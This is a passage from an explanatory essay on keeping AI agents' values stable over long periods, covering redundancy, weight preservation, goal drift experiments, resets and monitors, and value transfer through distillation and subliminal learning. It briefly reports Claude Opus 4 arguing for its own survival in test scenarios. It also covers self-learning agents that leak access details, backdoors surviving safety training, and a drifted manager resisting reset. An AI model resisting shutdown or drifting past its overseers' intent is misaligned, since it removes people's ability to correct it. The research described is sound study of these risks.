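For a computation of *w* steps, the number of runs per step grows as log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. Going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles the overhead per step.

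This calculation assumes that the vote counter never fails. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician von Neumann dropped that assumption and treated error as an essential part of how a machine works. He carried each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and repeatedly passed the bundle through a "restoring organ", which brought lines that disagreed back towards the majority value even though its own parts were faulty.

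Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, gives a formula that shows how far such a correction can go. Let a voting component work properly with probability ρ, and let each of its three inputs be right with probability ξ. The result is right with a probability of at least

$$\rho\,(3\xi^2 - 2\xi^3).$$

If a component works 99% of the time and its inputs are right 95% of the time, one round of voting raises reliability to 98.3% and a second to 98.9%. Reliability then levels off just below 99%, because an answer cannot be more reliable than the component that delivers it, but this is enough to stop errors from building up. Pippenger showed that alternating between computing and correcting gives reliable results in about twice the time if each component works at least 98.4% of the time.

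Von Neumann gave a rough argument that a job needing *L* perfect components can be done with on the order of *L* log *L* faulty ones, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it. They also claimed that some jobs cannot be done with fewer. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1990) found their proof of this second claim apparently incorrect, but established the same limit for the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) showed that "almost all" functions need only a constant multiple of the hardware that perfect components would require. "Almost all" refers to the set of all possible functions, so the result may not apply to the ones a manager needs, but even a logarithmic increase in hardware would be manageable.

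### Failures that voting cannot repair

All of these results hold only if errors are at least roughly independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, and no error-correcting code inside that computer can recover them. Keeping copies in many places protects against this, if the owner replaces each copy as it is lost. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy them all.

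Even a small risk shared by all the copies matters far more than the one-in-a-billion figure for nine copies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. If that risk stayed constant and every such disaster also destroyed every copy, the manager would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The real risk to the copies should be lower, since asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly by blocking out the sun, and machines could run on nuclear power. But adding a tenth copy in the same world would barely reduce that risk.

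Shared software is a more ordinary danger. A bug in the repair program could write the same mistake into all nine copies in one night. The owner can guard against this by keeping some copies offline, using independently written repair programs, and never repairing all the copies at once.

Voting fails against tampering because an intruder can make the same change in three copies out of five. The altered version then wins the next vote, and the repair program overwrites the two unaltered copies. An ordinary checksum doesn't help, since the intruder can calculate a new one. A better safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the owner publishes the hash widely, anyone can use it to identify a clean copy, however many others have been altered. The intruder would then have to delete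 every clean copy or corrupt the computers that do the checking. *AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about threats of worldwide destruction, because a hack might do damage in a highly centralised world that it could not do in a decentralised one.

### Getting the same manager back

A perfect file of parameters is useless without the program that turns them into decisions, the software libraries it needs, and a machine that can run them. A reader's comment under the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested restarting old models from time to time, and noted that this would cost more if the old software was hard to install. An owner who restarted a model regularly would also discover that something was missing while people who could replace it were still around. In the long run, a new computer can imitate an old one exactly, but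 only if somebody kept a full description of what the old one did.

That description has to cover details as small as the order in which numbers are added. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a format that can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding either of them to 1 first gives 1, and adding the other still gives 1.

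The chips that run language models split long sums into parts and add them in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split can depend on how many requests the system is processing together, so other people's requests can change how the sums behind an answer are rounded. This usually makes no difference, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost equally likely next words, and the rest of the text may then differ.

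Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four fairly small models. Each model always chose its most probable next word, so in theory it should have given the same answer every time. The researchers tested twelve set-ups, varying the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. On AIME'24, a set of thirty competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups when it calculated in bfloat16. With 32-bit numbers the variation disappeared. The small number of problems exaggerates the variation. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point in bfloat16 and 0.1 in 32-bit.

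Two copies of a manager can therefore have identical files and still make different choices in the same case. This difference is not value drift, because the stored parameters stay the same and the next decision starts from them again. But it could determine whether the forest fund sells a piece of land. The manager may have been nearly indifferent between two words early in its reasoning, but not about the sale.

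Rounding differences also complicate error correction, since a vote among repeated computations works best when all working machines agree exactly. An inspector who reruns a decision and gets a different answer can't immediately tell whether the cause is a fault, an intrusion or harmless rounding. Yuan and colleagues propose storing parameters in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which greatly reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee identical results. *LLM-42* proposes a way to make outputs fully repeatable. An owner who wants the manager to persist has good reason to pay for a method like these.

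### What developers have promised

Storing a retired model costs little, but its developer decides whether to do it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as it exists, the weights (parameters) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* set 3 April 2026 as the last day of access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models.

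Anthropic has promised to store its models but not to keep them in service. It says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. According to its *Model deprecations* page, requests to retired models fail, although the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It has already made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic announced that the model would stay available to paying subscribers, but it did not promise the same for every later model.

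If a company promises to keep the files only for as long as it exists, every copy depends on the company's survival. If the company had a 1% chance of closing each year, the promise would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, however many copies the company kept. A successor company or a public archive might take over the files, but the promise doesn't require it.

The promise also applies whether or not a model behaved well. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values, and it resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options. Opus 4 retired in June 2026, and if Anthropic keeps its promise, it will preserve whatever in the model's parameters produced that behaviour as exactly as the rest. A stored copy keeps a manager's faults as well as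 its virtues, but once the manager is working and learning, its values may change even if every bit is processed correctly.

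## Keeping a working manager from drifting

Error correction ensures that a computer stores a manager's parameters correctly and runs its program as written. It doesn't prevent changes that the program itself makes, and a manager has to change to do its work. The forest fund's manager, for example, must find out which beetles have arrived, what timber costs and which villagers keep their promises, and adjust its rules of thumb accordingly.

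Suppose the manager uses a single number for how much jobs matter, both to predict whether the villagers will accept a proposal and to judge whether the proposal is good. The number starts at 0.2, against 1 for trees. Each year, the manager correctly learns from negotiations that the villagers care about jobs slightly more than it had assumed, so it raises the number by 0.02. After 40 years the number reaches 1, and the manager cares as much about jobs as about trees. By learning what the villagers value, it has come to share their values. The computer did every sum correctly and all nine backup copies contain the same wrong number, so comparing the copies wouldn't reveal the error.

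Using one number for prediction and another for the manager's own aims would have prevented this. Hanson and Christiano left open whether builders can separate a capable manager's values from the rest of its thinking. If builders can do this, an owner can protect the values like any other file. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that without such a separation, it is hard to be confident that learning will never shift the values.

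People's values also change with hunger, age and social pressure. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that these changes probably helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such causes of change in an AI. New facts and arguments can also change values, but they are harder to remove because a manager needs them for its job.

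### Drift within a single task

An AI agent can drift even if its parameters never change. A language model's behaviour also depends on its context, the text it is working from, which in a long task includes a record of everything it has done so far.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI each manage a simulated investment fund, with each step representing one trading quarter. Standing instructions gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News stories and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, in this case profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how much the share of the budget invested in line with the model's original goal fell under this pressure. For example, a fall from 80% without pressure to 60% under pressure would give a score of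 0.2.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, models with the emissions goal had average scores between 0.25 and 0.37, and models with the profit goal had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. When the instructions added that this was the model's "one and only goal", the drift nearly disappeared.

In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions until the fund was large enough, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters its only lapse was a slight failure to sell its old stocks. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong things. An owner should worry about this kind of drift, because a manager that spends thirty years raising money for a forest may keep raising money after it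 has enough.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. The models seem to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but this evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

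A model's character can change in conversation too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of three other models that separates the usual helpful assistant from characters such as ghosts and prophets. They tracked each model's position along this direction in conversations of up to 15 turns.

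The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user described emotional troubles or pressed them about AI self-awareness. In a separate test, models that had moved further from the assistant were more likely to give harmful answers, though the correlation was moderate.

A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. Ordinary requests for explanations could bring it back after it had drifted. This drift is more like a person behaving differently in different company than like human succession, in which each successor starts from where the last one ended.

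Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift directly, by stopping the internal activity from moving too far from the assistant's end. On prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. It might not help a forest manager much, because a manager can remain a polite assistant while coming to care more about jobs than trees.

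Since the parameters stayed the same in all these experiments, an owner could undo the drift by clearing the context. That is harder when an agent keeps what it has learned.

### Agents that keep what they learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests before this experience, but only 54.4% with its notes in the context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

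Changes to the parameters had a similar effect. The researchers trained two small models for 200 steps on tasks that the models set for themselves. The models' safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually throughout. Like the forest manager, who was right about the villagers, a customer-service agent in the researchers' other example could correctly learn from its records that refunds go with good ratings, and then start offering refunds that nobody asked for.

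*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal assistants behave worse after learning from earlier tasks. It compared assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with paired assistants that could not. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first did ordinary tasks that encouraged it to become more efficient or thorough, then faced tasks in which the same habits could do harm. In one example, a lesson from an earlier task led the updated assistant to disclose access details that the new task didn't require, while the assistant that could not update itself kept them private.

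Updating raised the task completion rate in all but one comparison, but it also caused safety failures that the frozen assistants did not have. However, Das and colleagues searched for sequences that would produce such failures, and they chose safety tests that the frozen assistants could pass. Their study therefore shows that useful learning can cause harm later, but not how often it does or whether frozen assistants are generally safe.

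### How often to reset

The simplest remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to reset a manager often to a state that the owner has tested thoroughly. The manager then has less time to drift, and testers only have to consider what it might do after a short period of experience. But a manager that constantly forgets what it has learned cannot act competently.

Suppose a water company has been trying for thirty years to flood a valley in the forest. The manager has learned which of the company's surveys are reliable, which promises the company broke and what it wanted when it last offered a compromise. If the owner resets the manager every year, the manager loses this knowledge and the company can make the same misleading offer again.

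A simple model shows what the owner has to weigh. Let each reset cost *C* in lost knowledge. Let a manager that has not yet drifted do so with probability *h* each year, and let a drifted manager do damage worth *D* a year until the next reset. If resets come every *T* years and drift is fairly rare, the expected yearly cost is about

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{hDT}{2}.$$

The second term has a 2 in it because drift happens, on average, halfway between resets. The cost is lowest when

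$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{hD}}.$$

If a reset costs 1 million, the chance of drift is 1% a year and a drifted manager wastes 2 million a year, the owner should reset the manager every ten years, at a total cost of about 200,000 a year. Resetting every year would cost about 1 million a year, and resetting every thirty years about 300,000. But a drifted manager might sign the valley away permanently, and if that raises the damage to 200 million a year, the owner should reset it every year. Nobody knows the chance of drift for any real manager, and the calculation holds only if a drifted manager can't prevent its own reset.

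The owner could make resets easier by having the old manager leave notes for the new one, but the old manager may already have drifted when it writes them.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in the same kind of simulated fund in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The newer models they tried pursued profit for 30 quarters with almost no drift, despite pressure to cut emissions. The researchers then had these models take over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted, with the record of its run in their context. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

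In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters cutting emissions as a temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Most of the other models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the old stocks.

These results depend heavily on the task. When the models took over the queue in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first, most of them recovered. Confusion about the instructions may also have caused part of the drift. GPT-5 mini stuck to profit consistently only when its instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held. Every model in the first takeover test inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so the test is weak evidence of how often a record would mislead a successor.

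Still, a reset isn't complete if the fresh manager reads the old one's account of events. The owner could hand over the original letters and contracts instead, but a manager that reads thirty years of letters is exposed to much of what may have changed its predecessor. Recording where each note came from would also help, because someone could then trace a bad one and remove whatever relied on it. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, MemTX.

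### Judges and reviewers who know less

An owner can get a fresh opinion without resetting the working manager. For a hard or important decision, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting a new copy with the original values and telling it only what it needs to judge the case. If the water company offers 500 hectares elsewhere in return for the valley, the new copy can consider the offer without the habits the manager has formed over thirty years of bargaining.

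Somebody still has to decide what to tell the judge and in what order, since the order may affect the verdict. The owner can start several judges, inform them in different ways, and let some of them advise on how to inform the rest before they all discuss the case. This removes only some of the arbitrariness. It also requires explaining the same dispute to many copies, which may be worth doing for the dispute about the valley but not for every dispute about a broken fence.

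Everyday work needs a check that takes less effort, such as review by copies that have seen less. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a researcher who spends a long time on a subject, while copies that spend much less time on it have to approve each new insight or design. The copies may not be able to judge how good every idea is, but they can stop a catastrophic one. This review slows the work and blocks some good ideas that take a long time to understand, such as letting small fires burn to prevent larger ones.

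Some evidence suggests that a monitor can catch trouble without redoing the work. Das and colleagues found that monitoring their assistants' written reasoning reduced unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. But reviewers can drift too, since they have to read some of what the manager read. Even a few unaffected reviewers can raise the alarm and have the manager and the other reviewers reset. Gong and colleagues point out that reviewers can also go wrong more slowly, because a reviewer that learns from work it has already approved may become surer of its own blind spots. The owner should therefore reset the reviewers as well as the manager.

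Repeatedly resetting the manager may raise ethical problems. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that these would be severe if the manager were a human mind, and that AI systems might also matter morally.

### What a vote can and cannot correct

Voting works well against drift that is random. Suppose nine copies of the manager, with different histories, vote on whether to give up the valley, and each has independently drifted with a probability of 0.1. The drifted copies control the result only if there are at least five of them, which happens with a probability of

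$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{9-k} \approx 0.0009.$$

The vote reduces a risk of one in ten to about one in 1,100. But the risk stays that low only if the owner keeps replacing drifted copies, just as a storage system has to keep repairing damaged bits. If the same nine copies keep working and each sound copy has a 10% chance of drifting every year, about 52% of them will have drifted after seven years, and the drifted copies will probably be a majority.

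If one argument persuades all nine copies, the vote gives no protection. Even a small chance of this adds more risk than all the random drift. If the chance of such an argument is 1%, the total risk is about 1.1%, and enlarging the panel to 99 copies could not bring it below 1%.

Exact copies are especially vulnerable to this because they share any flaw in their reasoning. For example, the water company might find an argument that flooding the valley would save more forest in the long run, and the argument might be wrong in a way that the original manager could never notice. Every fresh judge would then accept it, whatever order it heard the evidence in, and so would every reviewer with the same design. This would be a false belief and not a change of values, since the manager would still want to protect the forest, but the valley would be flooded anyway.

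Copies might also drift in the same direction without any clever argument. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most. If that is right, copies left to work alone would tend towards the same mode, and a calculation that assumes they drift independently would be far too optimistic. Managers with different designs would probably share fewer flaws, but the owner would first have to give each design the same values.

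### Avoiding the question

Some questions may unsettle the manager however carefully the owner presents them. The fresh judges might disagree irreconcilably about them, or show another sign of drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious enough institution could refuse to let its systems think about such questions. It would settle for a safe option that is not the best, and build weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from the other systems. It could go further and halt all philosophy, or even all technological progress, to prevent new dilemmas.

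A weak filter can block an argument that has already caused trouble. It is much harder to see how it would block a new argument that exploits a flaw nobody has noticed and that the manager itself finds sound. The owner could ban anything that looks like philosophy, but practical decisions often depend on philosophical questions. If disease is killing the ash trees, the manager has to decide whether a genetically engineered ash still belongs in the forest the owner left it to protect. A manager forbidden to consider this question has to refuse the new trees, and may lose all its ash trees.

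Halting technological development has a bigger downside. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that a civilisation that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A forest fund couldn't halt the world's technological development in any case. An owner can also sacrifice too much for stability, if the manager keeps the old values by giving up most of what they were meant to achieve.

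### From hours to centuries

The experiments on drift are very short for a claim about persisting indefinitely. The longest tests by Arike and colleagues ran to a little over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a novel.

In their most encouraging result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought across 240 runs. If the runs were independent, that record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run. Each run covered ten simulated quarters, so a century is equivalent to forty runs. At that failure rate, the chance of lasting a century without drift would be about 60%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would be below 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but it would take about 12,000 runs without drift to show a 99% chance of lasting a century.

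More runs of the same kind would not settle the question, because the simulated quarters all resemble one another. Over a real century, a manager would meet technologies, opponents and arguments that nobody had included in the test. The models in the fund experiments also got their goals from written instructions, so the results provide little evidence about values that training has put into the parameters.

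In other ways the tests may be too harsh. They put the models under stronger and more persistent pressure than most real work would. Newer models resisted pressure that had made older ones drift, and the models in the fund experiments have since been superseded, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems.

Gong and colleagues add that a single failure does not establish drift across updates. Researchers have to show that the change persists in later versions or affects how the system changes next. The experiment with 200 steps of self-training comes closest to showing this, because safety declined over repeated measurements. The experiments show several ways a working agent can drift, but they don't provide a value for *h* that an owner could use to plan a century ahead.

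*AGI and Lock-in* judges it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, but gives no argument that rules out every source. Its most confident claim is that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, it also judges it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and suggests at least a 20% probability that this is feasible.

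These judgements date from 2023, before any of the experiments described here, and they concern an institution that can combine all the remedies. None of the experiments tested resets, fresh judges, reviewers and votes together, so drift in a single agent doesn't refute the judgements. But that institution is very rich, has no serious rivals and can stop progress if necessary, whereas the forest fund has to deal with a water company and keep learning.

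## Giving a new design the old manager's values

The forest fund can keep its manager steady with resets and reviewers, but it can't stop other people from building better managers. If the water company buys a system that finds weaknesses in contracts faster than the fund's manager can repair them, the owner has to upgrade or risk losing the valley. If the better system has a different architecture, the old manager's parameters won't fit into it, so someone has to train the old values into the new manager.

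### Four routes from one design to another

If the architecture stays the same, the developer can keep the old parameters and train them further, for example on recent forestry research. The successor then starts with everything the old manager had, including values that nobody could have written down. But each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on the new material, and nothing protects the parameters that a value depends on. The models that Shao and colleagues let train themselves became less safe in this way. Faults can be harder to lose, and Gong and colleagues point to studies in which backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, survived later safety training.

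Distillation works between any two architectures. The developer asks the old manager, called the teacher, many questions and trains the new one, called the student, to answer as the teacher did. The student learns what the teacher decided in those cases but not why, and it learns nothing directly about cases the developer didn't ask about. A written answer also leaves out how close the decision was. If the teacher would refuse one offer for land 90% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the student will probably see each offer refused once and have no reason to treat them differently.

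The developer can recover some of this information by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities. One common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where *p_T(v)* is the teacher's probability for the word *v* and *p_S(v)* is the student's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities, so the student gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If the two designs divide text into different fragments, the developer can compare them only on the fragments they share.

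The developer can bypass the old manager by training the successor on a written specification, made by turning the landowner's deed into documents and example decisions. The hundredth successor can learn from the same deed as the first, so errors don't build up from one successor to the next. But where the deed has gaps, each successor falls back on its general training.

How much of a value a manager passes on also depends on how its training documents express that value. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models a preference for bears by training them on documents that presented the bear as the animal people love most. Moving these statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the preference about as strong, but the models passed on much less of it when they later taught other models. Writing the statements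 in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference but also reduced what they passed on. Two managers could therefore seem equally committed to the forest but differ greatly in how much of that commitment they pass on to their successors.

The old manager can also act as judge. The new manager proposes two answers, the old one picks the better, and training makes answers like it more likely. Because the judge only has to recognise a good decision, it might be able to train a successor more capable than itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. This is progress on the method, but it doesn't show that the judge's values pass to the successor. If both proposals would flood the valley, the judge can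 only choose the less harmful flood. Where the judge is easy to mislead, the successor may also learn to win its approval without serving the forest. And the method assumes that the judge applies the standard its owner gave it, which it may not.

Training a model on verdicts about which of two answers is better can also pass on a preference unrelated to those answers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) took existing collections of paired answers in which one answer was marked as better. They measured how much an instruction to love owls increased a model's preference for the answer marked as better, and kept the pairs with the largest increase. A student model trained on those pairs wrote about owls more often, although the collections had nothing to do with owls.

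### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation has a similar side effect, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything else. A student model trained on the remaining answers, without the instruction, sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal.

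They found it only when the teacher and student shared a base model, the general-purpose model that developers train further for particular uses. Their theory explains why a common starting point would help, and a simplified version is short. Let both models start from the same parameters, and let the teacher's training move its parameters by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

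$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction, whatever the questions are about. The argument doesn't cover a student that starts with different parameters, because the same change to them would have a different effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must start with the same parameters, since the link between cats and particular numbers depends on internal structures that two separately initialised networks would not share.

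Tang and colleagues tested this on small models that differed in known ways. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any of the control students did. The control students had learned from a teacher with no special preference.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
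| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and different order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. One pair with different initial parameters and data order, however, showed a gain of 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it weakened the students' general command of language.

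Experiments on larger models come closer to the original finding. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Qwen students trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. The results for a skill were much the same. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated questions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after being trained on the answers, though it remained far behind the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

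A preference can pass between different models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled numbers. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears did so in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them the foreign teacher passed on more than a teacher built from the student's own base model. But much of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the teacher's probabilities included the probability of the word "bear" at each point, even though the training text did not mention bears. In a test with two Pythia models, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all transfer from the smaller to the larger.

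Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model family to another, even after a filter has removed every explicit reference to it. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work traced this to subtle clues in the text, which human readers and AI judges could often identify. The preferences that pass reliably between designs therefore seem to be mostly those a careful reader could find. An owner who wants a new design to protect the forest should train it on material about protecting the forest.

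The hidden channel is a bigger concern when the old and new managers are related. If the fund trains the new manager from the same base model as the old one, even the old manager's answers about fence repairs might pass on its faults, and reading the answers would not reveal them.

### Is it an artefact?

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA, a way of training a large model with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original parameters and adds a correction that has far fewer adjustable numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, about 17 million, a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536 adjustable numbers. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction. They trained students on 10,000 examples and found that the effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared when they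 trained all the parameters. If they were right, a developer could avoid subliminal learning by training the whole model.

Feng and colleagues found two reasons why this doesn't hold. First, the earlier comparison had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but the lowest ranks need much larger steps. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. Second, the result depended on the amount of data. With 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, the student with all its parameters trained also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of examples many times did not have the same effect.

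Their explanation is that restrictions on training favour simple solutions, and a fondness for cats is a simple change that accounts for many slightly unusual numbers. They suggest that complicated traits may need less restriction, but this is still a hypothesis. Almost all of this research concerns favourite animals and similar preferences. A landowner's values are much more complicated, so these experiments are poor evidence of how fully they would pass on.

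The correction does not affect another result from Nief and colleagues, which matters more for deliberate transfer. They trained one Qwen student under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, then asked about its favourite animal. Its answers mentioned the wolf, its teacher's favourite, 98% of the time under the same instruction, but less than 1% of the time under Qwen's standard instruction. A trait can therefore be present in the parameters but appear only in a context that resembles training. A forest manager that learned its values from written case files might protect the trees when it reads a file but not when it negotiates.

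### What repeated copying loses

A long line of successors could lose more than any single transfer. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, followed models through repeated generations, each of which learned from text the previous one had written. The simplest were word-counting models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When trained only on their predecessors' output, they lost four in five of their rare words in twelve generations. When 30% of each generation's training text came from the original book, they kept 75% of those words. When each generation trained on the original book and the text of all earlier generations, they kept all of them.

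Le then trained a small language model, OPT-125m, to remember facts about 2,000 fictional people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities. In some lineages, every generation started from the same early parameters and was trained on the new text. In others, each generation started from the previous generation's parameters. In both, 30% of the text gave the true current facts and the previous model wrote the rest. A comparison group also went back to the early parameters at each generation, but was trained only on true text.

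| | Correct, nobody moves | Correct, 40% move each generation | Outdated answers, 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored parameters | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Inherited parameters | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| Only true text | 55% | 53% | at most 3% |

Models that inherited parameters kept more knowledge, even more than the group trained only on true text, because each generation's training added to the knowledge already in the parameters. They also kept more facts that were no longer true. But in a test on the abstracts of scientific papers, models with inherited parameters lost more of their ability to handle rare words than models that restarted each time from the early parameters.

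These experiments measured knowledge, and values differ in one important way. If a lineage forgets where somebody lives, the next batch of true text can correct it. Nothing in the world can tell a manager that the landowner cared about the old oaks. Only the landowner or a record of his values can do that, so the record has to do the work that true text did in the experiments. Le's model of a lineage then applies to individual commitments, such as "never sell the valley". Let φ be the probability that a successor learns a commitment from the original record, and σ the probability that it learns it from its predecessor if the record fails. When the commitments themselves don't change, the share *q* that the lineage still holds follows

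$$q_{t+1} = \varphi + (1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,q_t, \qquad q^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-(1-\varphi)\,\sigma},$$

where *q\** is the level at which the share settles. Suppose that σ is 95%. If successors learn only from their predecessors, 60% of the commitments remain after ten handovers and eventually none do. If each successor has a 30% chance of learning any commitment from the record, the share never falls below about 90%. Even a 10% chance would hold it at 69%.

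The rarest things would probably disappear first here too. "Trees matter" affects thousands of decisions, so it appears throughout the student's training data. An exception that came up once in thirty years is more like a rare word. A developer could make this worse by tidying up the old manager's answers before training on them. When Le kept only the half of the generated text with the highest probability under the model, just 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. A filter like this might remove the manager's one refusal to flood the valley as if it were an error.

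The corresponding danger with inherited parameters is that they can carry habits as well as values. A successor that inherits both a concern for the forest and the habit of putting out every fire to protect it may keep the habit long after the reason for it has gone.

### Value profiles across model families

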